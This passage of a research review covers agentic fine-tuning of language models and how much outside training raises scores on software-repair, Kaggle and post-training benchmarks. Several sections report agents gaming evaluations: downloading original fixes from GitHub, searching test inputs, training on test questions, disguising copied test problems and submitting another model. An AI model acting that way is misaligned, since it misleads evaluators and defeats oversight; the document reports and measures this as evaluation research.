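| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 42.8% / 31.5% / 45.5% | 56.8% / 66.5% / 66.8% |
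| BFCL, 24 turns | 4.8% / 3.8% / 10.5% | 37.8% / 45.0% / 47.2% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 29.8% / 27.0% / 33.1% | 40.8% / 49.4% / 50.4% |

Standard training raised all four scores by 7 to 20 points under the full turn limit but lowered all four under a quarter of that limit.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the reason by putting the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after training and scoring its next action. FrozenLake is simple enough that they could calculate the value of every move, and in DeepCoder-MT they used the share of unit tests that the code passed. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the action, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model also finished more of the tasks with an inserted mistake than the untrained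 model did, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT.

Standard training therefore seems to have improved recovery much more than the choice of a first step. This makes sense if the turn limit is generous, because the agent can try something, see that it failed and try again without penalty. Varying the limit during training made retries less dependable and rewarded good early decisions. Models trained this way beat the untrained model even with a quarter of the turns. Reinforcement learning can thus improve the early decisions that matter when turns are scarce, but the standard method does little to encourage them.

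Recovery can also help a model solve more tasks without teaching it any unusual actions. In tests on Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own. Small differences multiply over a long run, so the untrained model may still be very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. By the end of the trained model's successful runs, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole run reached about 228, compared with 26 for the untrained model's successful runs. These figures include the written reasoning, so part of the difference may be in wording rather than strategy.

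The results come from small models, and most of the tasks are much shorter than a software repair. The available pass@k figures for software repair agents compare different kinds of training but don't include the model before any agentic training.

### Learning without a teacher

Training models on their own successes did little to improve software repair in Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym experiments or in those of Wang, Li and colleagues. The latter experiments are an imperfect test of latent planning, because the models had already learned from a larger model's trajectories. That earlier training may have brought out most of what self-training could.

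Their repeated attempts show more clearly what guidance adds. The table gives scores for their 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested the longer guidance as an alternative to their one-sentence hints.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own successes | 44.0% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Successes with longer guidance | 45.6% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Successes with short hints | 51.2% | 67.0% | 70.2% |

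Short hints and more detailed plans in the training data led to the same pass@5, but short hints led to a much better score on a single attempt. Perhaps the model learned more when it had to work out the details itself. The models trained with hints also did better than the alternatives on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, although all the training tasks were in Python. This is more consistent with the models learning better working habits than with their learning new facts about Python libraries.

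Reinforcement learning without a teacher can achieve much more than these rounds of self-training. Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model through self-play, in which the same model inserted bugs and repaired them. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, even though these benchmarks use written issue reports and the training tasks did not. The model also did better than a version trained by reinforcement learning on issues and tests that people had written or selected.

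This gain came from self-play, during which the model had no teacher's plans to learn from. The planning may have been latent, or the model may have discovered new strategies by trying them and seeing which tests passed. Earlier supervised fine-tuning may also have taught it some of the necessary habits. Wei and colleagues report results only for single attempts, so it's unclear whether the model learned to repair new kinds of bug or became more reliable on those it could already repair. Practice in repairing bugs was essential, since training the model only to insert bugs made it worse at resolving issues.

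### Weak and strong teachers

If a model only needs to be shown how to use an ability it already has, a weak teacher should do nearly as well as a strong one. In Thangarajah and colleagues' first experiment, Claude's plans helped much more than those of either Qwen model, which is some evidence against this. But the model received those plans during the test, and they could include facts about the particular bug. A model trained on Claude's plans for other issues would have to find each new bug itself.

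The evidence on training is harder to interpret. Yang, Lieret and colleagues changed the teacher and the amount of data together, and in the study by Wang, Li and colleagues, the weaker model that wrote the hints could see the correct fix. A better test would use only issues that both a weak and a strong teacher had solved, and train on equal numbers of trajectories from each. Otherwise the strong teacher's data would also include harder issues, and any advantage might come from the tasks rather than the planning.

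### Training the parts separately

Another approach is to teach the component skills first and see how much agentic training is still needed. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) starts with Agentless, a fixed workflow in which a program takes the model through finding a bug, fixing it and checking the result. The model practises each step without having to decide what to do next. According to the paper, this training gave the model transferable skills in finding bugs, repairing code and reflecting on its own work, and made it efficient to later adapt the model to the SWE-agent scaffold.

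If a few trajectories are enough after such training, they may mostly teach the model to put the parts in order and use the tools. That would still be planning, but much simpler than working out how to solve an unfamiliar problem.

Yang, Liu and colleagues measured how much practice in single-step repair helps a model working as an agent. After reinforcement learning on such repairs, their model's average score rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a fixed workflow and from 49.8% to 50.8% as an agent in OpenHands, where its pass@4 rose from 64.2% to 65.0%. The agent's gain amounts to only about five issues. However, their model had already trained on agent trajectories, whereas *Kimi-Dev* taught the component skills first, so the result may understate how much those skills help a model that is new to working as an agent.

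### Failed and loosely checked attempts

Suppose training on the failed attempts that rejection sampling discards raised scores as much as training on successful attempts at the same issues. The gain would then have to come from something both share, such as valid tool calls, a sensible order of steps or the habit of running tests, and not from correct solutions. This would make it more likely that the model could already repair the code and only needed to learn how to work as an agent.

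Even if the gains were equal, some of the planning could still have come from the teacher. In a failed attempt at the `parse_duration` repair, a model might find the right function, diagnose the loop correctly and then mishandle one unusual input. Trajectory SFT would train the student to imitate every good step in that attempt, so the student could learn a great deal about planning if the attempt came from a strong teacher. The student's own failed attempts would make a stricter comparison because they contain nothing from a teacher.

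The strongest sign that training doesn't need strict checks comes from *SERA* (2026), which trains a 32-billion-parameter software agent on attempts that start from randomly chosen functions. It checks these attempts with "soft" verification, which is looser than a full test suite. The agent scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. Generating the data and training the model cost $2,000 in total. The developers estimate that their method matches SWE-smith, which keeps only attempts that pass the tests, at 1/57 of the cost. About 8,000 trajectories, enough to specialise the model in one repository, cost $1,300, or 16 cents each.

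A trajectory can therefore be useful without a strict test of its final patch. Consistent with this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found no detectable difference when they used stricter tests. But loosely checked attempts aren't the same as failed ones, since many may be correct. *SERA* changes both the source of the tasks and the check, so we can't tell from its match with SWE-smith how much the check matters.

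## How much room is left once developers train models as agents themselves?

Training by outside groups still raises the scores of models that their developers have already trained as agents, but usually by less than it raised those of older models. The seven released models that Shibaev and colleagues tested, most of them built on Qwen2.5-Coder, gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. Gains on the more recent models described below range from nothing to about 15 points. Developers may therefore have already achieved much of the possible improvement. But newer models also start from higher scores, outside groups train on very different amounts of data, and a better scaffold can sometimes raise a score as much as the training did.

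### METR's measurement on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR compared how much OpenAI's own training had improved GPT-4 with how much METR could improve it afterwards. METR wanted a rough estimate of the safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements.

The 195 tasks came from 12 families. They included writing a web server, repairing a faulty machine, easy hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment, but question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that limit.

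| Model | Scaffold | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

The simple scaffold let the model run shell commands and Python code. The elaborate one added tools for editing files, browsing, viewing images and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

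OpenAI's training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two public agents of the time, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain library, did worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

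Some of METR's choices probably exaggerated OpenAI's contribution. METR spent only a day or two on example prompts for the base model, so better prompting might have raised the 5%. It also kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which may have inflated the differences between agents of about that strength.

METR may have underestimated what outsiders could add for two other reasons. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which offered supervised training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. More importantly, METR never trained the acting model on demonstrations. The 8 points measure the effect of tools, prompts and choosing among eight actions, so they are weak evidence of how much agentic fine-tuning would have added.

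### Agentic training inside the companies

Developers have since made agentic training a large part of building a model. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the whole process in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. The team generated about 800,000 software tasks with automatic checks in more than nine programming languages, about 18 times as many tasks as OpenSWE contains. A larger Qwen model attempted tasks in six scaffolds, and the team added its successful attempts to a midtraining phase of trillions of tokens, mostly ordinary code and text.

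After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained separate expert models for web development, tool use in various coding programs, single-reply questions and software engineering. Reinforcement learning increased the software engineering expert's average attempt from 50 turns to 130. The team then distilled all the experts into one model.

Much of this work targets failures that an outsider could once have fixed with little effort. The software expert lost reward for attempts it left unfinished, and the team separately penalized individual tokens in invalid tool calls. The team also wrote the training data in many tool formats. With the amount of data held constant, more formats raised scores on SWE-bench Verified.

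Other developers train on a similar range of tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on 125,000 examples of software agents working in several scaffolds, 389,000 examples of single repair steps and 490,000 terminal examples. They then used reinforcement learning in separate stages, including stages for tool use, competitive programming and software repair. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on debugging, terminal work, web development and general tool use. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* that Moonshot AI varied the scaffold while training Kimi K3.

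Even so, strong models can still fail on an unfamiliar format. The Qwen team tested whether models could write tool calls correctly for five coding scaffolds. GLM-4.7 wrote them correctly 100% of the time in one scaffold and never in another. GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next never fell below 83%. The test favours Qwen3-Coder-Next because the team used its own internal benchmarks to choose the training data. But the other models' results show that there may still be a lot of room for improvement when an evaluator picks a scaffold the model handles poorly.

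### Outside gains on newer models

Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which Qwen had already trained as a coding agent, on 576 trajectories. Its score rose by 10 points in the scaffold used for training and by less than 4 in each of two others. This fits the idea that the model had little room left to improve, but 576 trajectories is also very little data.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by reinforcement learning on 2,699 tasks, with a separate run for each of three scaffolds. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6.4 points in OpenHands, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode. These gains are based on each run's highest score on the benchmark itself, so they partly reflect luck. The average score over the later part of each run would be fairer.

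In the OpenHands run, the agent also seems to have learned to check its work more carefully, which the developer's training had not fully taught it to do. At the start, it reread a file after changing it in 73.6% of attempts, and by the end it did so in 98.1%. It looked at 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5, and its attempts grew from 47 turns to 83. Its ability to recover from errors changed much less. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that ended in success rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved recovery, but they used smaller models and mostly shorter tasks.

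A smaller model from the same generation gained more. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% using reinforcement learning alone, with no stronger model to imitate. They trained it on about 6,000 SWE-smith tasks. The model had solved roughly 5,000 of these in some but not all of four attempts. They also hid the repository's history and blocked most network access, after the agent had learned to download the original source code. The gain of nearly 15 points suggests that developers' own training can leave considerable room for improvement.

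The weakest result for a strong model comes from KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which Kuaishou trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an elaborate process for this family of models, with working environments in many programming languages, repaired versions of nearly successful attempts, and a filter for step quality. Du and colleagues found that the model scored 4.2 points higher than its base in OpenCode and 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Kuaishou reports its own results in Claude Code.

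### Points gained and failures removed

A model that scores 7% can gain 50 points, while one that scores 64% cannot. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the remaining failures the training removed. If U is the score before training and T the score after it, both in percent, then

share of failures removed = (T − U) / (100 − U)

The success rate of Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, so training removed about 15% of its failures (13.6 of 93.0 points). The success rate of Du and colleagues' model rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, which removed about 18% (6.4 of 36.0 points). The second model gained less than half as many points as the first, but training removed a slightly larger share of its failures.

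The table applies the same calculation to other results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training by | Model before training | Scaffold | Before → after | Points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | 7.0% → 20.6% | +13.6 | 15% |
| Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-agent | 6.8% → 40.2% | +33.4 | 36% |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OpenHands | 22.0% → 64.0% | +42.0 | 54% |
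| Thangarajah and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Claude Code | 42.8% → 52.8% | +10.0 | 17% |
| Thangarajah and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | +1.6 | 3% |
| He, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | mini-swe-agent | 41.8% → 56.4% | +14.6 | 25% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenHands | 64.0% → 70.4% | +6.4 | 18% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenCode | 57.2% → 66.6% | +9.4 | 22% |
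| Kuaishou | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude Code | 63.4% → 66.8% | +3.4 | 9% |
| Kuaishou | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | OpenHands | 67.4% → 67.0% | −0.4 | −1% |

Measured by the share of failures removed, the difference between generations is smaller than the raw points suggest, though the older models still show the largest reductions. METR's results are also closer together by this measure. OpenAI's training removed about 26% of the base model's failures, and METR's additions removed about 11% of those that remained.

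The share of failures removed isn't neutral either, because it treats all failures as equally easy to remove, and the ones a strong model has left are probably harder. Comparing the odds of success gives a different ranking. Pan and colleagues' training multiplied the odds by about 3.4 and Du and colleagues' by about 1.3, so on this scale the older model gained far more. Whether outside training has become less effective therefore depends partly on the scale, and the benchmark provides no basis for choosing one.

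### Prior training, data and teachers

The table can't show that the developer's agentic training caused the smaller gains, because the amount of outside training varies so much. Scale-SWE used over a hundred times as many trajectories as Thangarajah and colleagues. It raised Qwen3-30B-A3B to 64.0%, while Qwen's own coding model of the same size, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, has a published score of 51.6%. In that case, a model of that size could learn more than the developer's agentic training had taught it.

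Nvidia trained both Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 from the same 30-billion-parameter pretrained model. Nemotron-3-Nano scores 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, while Nemotron-Cascade 2, which Yang, Liu and colleagues trained later, scores 50.2%. Outsiders might find it hard to add those 11 points by training the finished Nemotron-3-Nano further, but Nvidia has also released the pretrained weights, so they can start again from there with a better recipe.

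A cleaner test would give the same further training to two versions of a model that differ only in how much agentic training they had before. The closest result here is Singhal and colleagues' midtraining comparison, which doesn't support the idea that earlier training leaves less room for improvement. When they tripled the fine-tuning data, the version midtrained on agent trajectories gained 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the version with no midtraining gained 2.6. Earlier agentic training may therefore help a model learn more from later training, at least before its score nears the top of the benchmark. But the version midtrained without trajectories gained 4.4 points, so the trajectories may account for little of the difference.

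Better teachers can also make further improvement possible, and later groups could use much stronger ones than Pan and colleagues had. An outsider fine-tuning the best model available has no stronger teacher to imitate, so imitation helps less. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger teacher, and both Du and colleagues and He, Zhang and colleagues used it without any teacher.

### A better scaffold can do as much

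Some fine-tuning by outside groups only raises a model to the score it already gets in another set-up without more training. Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to reach 52.8% in Claude Code, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports 51.4% for the model without this training in a different set-up. On these numbers, the training may mostly have made up for a poor fit between the model and Claude Code.

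Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shows a similar pattern. Du and colleagues measured 64.0% before training and 70.4% after it, both in OpenHands, but Yang, Liu and colleagues list 69.2% for the untrained model in the same scaffold, which would make the gain 1.2 points. The next version, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scores 67.4% in Du and colleagues' OpenHands tests. It scores 72.9% in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, higher than any trained model in Du and colleagues' comparison.

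These scores come from different groups, whose limits on turns, context and randomness may differ, so subtracting one from another is risky. Du and colleagues' own comparison is fairer in that respect because they tested every model under the same conditions. Their result shows that training helped under those conditions, but not that the trained model can now do better than the original could under the best conditions. An evaluator needs that second comparison too to know how much ability remains hidden.

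### Attempts that found nothing

A failed attempt at outside training is weak evidence that a model has no room left to improve. Le and colleagues gained almost nothing from training Qwen3-8B, which had a great deal of room. They fine-tuned the model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks in four scaffolds. One version compared rewards only between attempts in the same scaffold, and it raised the average score in those scaffolds by 0.48 points. The other compared rewards across all four and raised the average by 0.77 points. In a fifth scaffold, the scores changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points respectively, and neither change was statistically significant.

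The best version resolved only about 6% of the issues. Yet SWE-Lego's training brought a model of the same size and family to 42.2% in OpenHands, according to the comparison in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. The small gains therefore reflect the training method more than any limit of the model. Le and colleagues reused the same recorded attempts throughout their main runs, but collecting new ones halfway through training added only 0.13 points in the fifth scaffold. A model that rarely succeeds may produce too few good attempts to learn from, and imitating a stronger model has the advantage here.

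The choice of tasks can determine whether training improves even a strong model. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on four sets of 951 tasks each. A set of tasks that another Qwen model had solved in one to three of four attempts improved the score, but a random set did not. In the unscreened collection, 72.7% of the tasks were never solved in four attempts and 13.4% were solved every time, so only about one in seven was likely to teach the model anything. Anyone who tried only the random set would have wrongly concluded that the model had no room to improve.

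Developers' own training can also stall. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 49.8% in OpenHands before the software stages of its reinforcement learning, and the finished model scores 50.2%. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a much larger gain from another in-house experiment, in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The two models have a similar number of parameters, but Qwen3-30B-A3B started with a lower score on a different benchmark, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

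### When the benchmark runs out first

High scores on SWE-bench Verified leave little room for any method to show an effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Qwen3.6-27B solves 76.2% of the problems without further training, which leaves 23.8% unsolved. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the whole benchmark. In the extreme case where the model fails every faulty problem and no amount of skill would help, training could add only about 8 points. A 4-point gain would then remove half of the fixable failures, though only 17% of all failures. Models do pass some faulty problems, sometimes because they remember the original fix, so the true share of fixable failures removed lies between 17% and 50%.

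The same models have more room on other benchmarks. The table gives their scores without outside training, from the same source.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 51.4% | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.2% | 51.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 72.4% | 57.8% | 38.9% |

A low score shows that improvement is possible in principle, but not that modest training would achieve it. The gain from a second attempt gives some indication of whether it would. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solves 80.5% of issues at least once in two attempts, only 4.3 points more than in one. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Next gains 12 points from a second attempt, rising from 57.8% to 69.8%, so training that made it more reliable could still add a lot.

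The test set-up matters on SWE-bench Pro too. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 42.7% in SWE-agent and 38.7% in mini-swe-agent, far below the other group's figure of 57.8%. With a difference that large, an evaluator should check whether both groups hid the original fixes equally well. The Qwen team found that its agents learned to reconnect a repository to GitHub and download the fix, even after the team removed the obvious links.

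### Unusual and dangerous tasks

Developers concentrate on tasks that users want done and that a program can check. Public code repositories supply many such tasks, so an outsider should expect the least room for improvement in software repair. Few comparable collections exist for operating laboratory equipment or keeping a process running while someone tries to shut it down. A model may know most of what such a task requires and still use the tools badly because it has never practised with them. METR raised this possibility in 2024. Its 195 tasks were not meant to test dangerous abilities, and it thought that tasks closer to real threats might be less like those OpenAI had already optimised for, leaving more easy improvements.

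Nvidia's two models show that a developer's training can improve some agent skills much more than others. The newer training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 8.5% to 21.1% and the score on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations, from 49.0% to 58.9%. The score on BFCL, a test of tool calls, fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.9%. Testing with BFCL alone would therefore have missed the large room for improvement in terminal work.

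Refusals can also hide a model's ability on dangerous tasks. The training data for Nemotron-Cascade 2 includes about 4,000 examples that teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. A model that refuses a task scores zero even if it could have done it, so further training that removes the refusals could raise the score sharply without teaching the model anything about the task. Ordinary coding benchmarks contain nothing a model would refuse, so they can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

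General agentic training may also leave less room for improvement on unusual tasks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* states that reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved other kinds of agent work, along with mathematics and general reasoning. If habits such as checking results carry over this widely, a model could already be well prepared for an unfamiliar dangerous task, and an outsider's fine-tuning would add less. The model might then lack only specialised knowledge, which a few hundred trajectories are unlikely to supply. The outside training experiments on recent models described here all measured software repair, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

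## Does agentic fine-tuning raise scores on machine-learning research tasks?

Agentic fine-tuning raises scores on machine-learning tasks, in one case by almost 35 points. The largest gains come from tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, such as Kaggle competitions, which are public contests to build predictive models from supplied data. There is much less evidence on open-ended research. Researchers have also begun asking agents to fine-tune other models. The models fine-tuned by the best agents now score about two thirds as high as the versions their original developers released.

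### How the tasks differ from bug-fixing

The tests for a software fix usually run in seconds and either pass or fail. In machine learning, an agent often has to train a model to test an idea, which can take hours, and the result is a score, such as accuracy, that could nearly always be higher. The agent therefore has to choose which experiments to run. With 12 hours to build a classifier for photographs of diseased leaves, it might first spend ten minutes training a small network to check that the data load correctly, or it might start a six-hour run immediately and lose half its time to a formatting mistake.

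*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a benchmark. The agent trains a model and submits predictions, and it earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have ranked high enough against the human competitors. The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. Most of the training studies use MLE-Bench Lite, the 22 competitions in the easiest group, each of which a person can solve in under two hours, according to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026). Each competition accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the Lite score, so small differences between scores mean little.

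RE-Bench is closer to research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks with human baselines. The training studies below report results on other benchmarks.

### Learning from slow experiments

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and each attempt takes a long time when experiments are slow. Experiments also finish at different times, so a system that learns from the first ones to finish will learn mostly from quick experiments.

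Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, saw this happen in a text-classification competition. Their agent writes a whole program in one reply, and it soon wrote only simple linear models that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher. They therefore multiplied each update by the running time of the program:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₖ Δtₖ · ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ) · Âₖ ]

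Here aₖ is the action in situation sₖ, Δtₖ is how long it ran, and Âₖ is its advantage. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write a program that takes one minute and one that takes ten. In the paper's analysis, the one-minute program supplies ten times as many results in a given period, and the weighting cancels out this difference.

That imbalance would arise over a short period, or if the system discarded late results. Over a long period, a machine that starts a new program only when the last one ends will finish fast and slow programs equally often, and the weighting could then favour slow programs too much. In the experiment, the weighting led the agent to slower and better methods, though average running times still tended to fall.

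In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) avoided running whole attempts during reinforcement learning. They took 10,000 situations from recorded trajectories and had the model choose only the next action in each. The reward is −1 for an error and 0 for a valid action that doesn't edit the code. For a successful edit, it is the change in score divided by the gap between the starting score and the best human score. If the starting accuracy is 0.70 and the best human accuracy is 0.90, an edit that raises accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80 earns 0.25. As in imitation, the model has the drawback of practising on another agent's history instead of its own. *AceGRPO* (2026) also trains on single steps, and prioritises those the model can learn most from.

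Another solution is to shrink the experiments. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* used language models to turn 60 competitions into 848 invented tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. This cut a program's average running time from 196 seconds to 14, which made it practical to train on whole attempts of up to 20 turns. But an agent that trains only on tiny datasets gets no practice deciding whether a six-hour run is worthwhile.

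Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, kept the long attempts but divided them at each experimental result. Everything the model wrote since the previous result forms one window, and the new result determines the reward for the whole window:

- −1 if the agent caused an error;
- −0.6 if there was no such error but also nothing to score;
- −0.4 for a valid result below the medal threshold;
- 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold.

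A valid result also gains 0.2 if it is better than the previous valid one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. Training can use each window as soon as its experiment ends. By then the model may have changed, so the researchers correct for the difference in each token's probability and drop tokens where the difference is too large. They also average the loss within each window first, so a long window counts no more than a short one.

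Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't compare several attempts at the same task, so it can update the model after a single resource-intensive experiment. The drawback is that the agent earns reward for almost anything it does in an easy competition.

### Scores on Kaggle competitions

The table shows how often agents won a medal on MLE-Bench Lite. *AceGRPO* reports 51.5% for a trained 30-billion-parameter model.

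| Model before training | Training | Scaffold | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on invented tasks | ReAct | 13.6% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning on invented tasks | ReAct | 18.2% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on invented tasks | ReAct | 13.6% → 27.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning in windows | MLExpert's own | 37.9% → 72.7% |
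| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The same | Claude Code | 42.4% → 69.7% |

The first three gains range from one to three competitions, and they depend on the scaffold. In the AIDE scaffold, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model won six medals in AIDE, while its trained version won five in ReAct, the simple loop used for training.

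The gain from MLExpert is much larger, between seven and eight competitions, and about 78% of it remains when the model runs in Claude Code instead. Du, Shi and colleagues excluded training tasks that overlapped with the benchmark. In their scaffold, the trained model matches Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two much larger models, and finishes one competition behind GPT-5.6 Sol (77.3%).

Larger models can reach similar scores without this training if the scaffold is good enough. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) lists 75.8% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 in the ML-Master 2.0 scaffold. On the full benchmark, *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counting the best of several runs.

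Liu and colleagues measured improvement over a starting script instead of medals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on nine tasks, first by imitating trajectories from GPT-4o mini and then by reinforcement learning. On ten held-out competitions, the average improvement rose from 1.6% before training to 15.9% after. Imitation alone gave almost no improvement on these competitions, while reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks gave about 3%, 6% and 16%. Across all 13 test tasks, three of which were also in the training set, the trained model averaged 16.4%, compared with 18.1% to 21.0% for GPT-5 in three scaffolds.

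However, two of the ten held-out competitions account for 79% of the trained model's average improvement. The median improvement is about 1.8%, so the result is weak evidence of a general skill.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's result is even weaker evidence about new tasks. Their trained Qwen2.5-3B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE by an average of 22% on 12 competitions. But they trained a separate copy on each competition, used the copy's score on that competition's test data as the reward, and reported the best of 128 programs. This shows that reinforcement learning can search well for a solution to one problem. In another competition, their agent took the shortcut of not training a model, and instead wrote code that calculated the evaluation measure and searched the test input for the best phrase.

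### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench tests whether agents can do post-training, the work that turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. The agent receives one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and one of seven target benchmarks. It has ten hours on a single H100 processor, with internet access but no starter code or training data. It may use any data and method, but may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model.

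The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own training made less difference. The table shows averages over the four models, in percent. "Few-shot" means the researchers put worked examples in the base model's prompt and did no training.

| Target benchmark | Base model | Base model, few-shot | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
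| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
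| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average in the original paper, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6) and GPT-5.2 (21.4). Opus 4.6's whole advantage over few-shot prompting comes from the tool-calling benchmark. The other six benchmarks contribute 17.5 points to its average and 18.0 to the few-shot average, so on those tasks ten hours of training did no better than a few examples in the prompt.

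The agents seem to have mostly brought out abilities the base models already had. A base model with no further training scores 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often fails to answer in the required form. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 overall with little more than training to follow instructions and use the required output format. They thought approaching the developers' level would need methods such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, as a second stage.

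Agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also reached 91% with SmolLM3-3B, compared with 84% for the developer's version. But the developers trained their models for many purposes, while the agents trained for one benchmark at a time.

### Cheating

A judging model checked each run's code and data, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. It found 23 violations by five agents in a later group, including 12 in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

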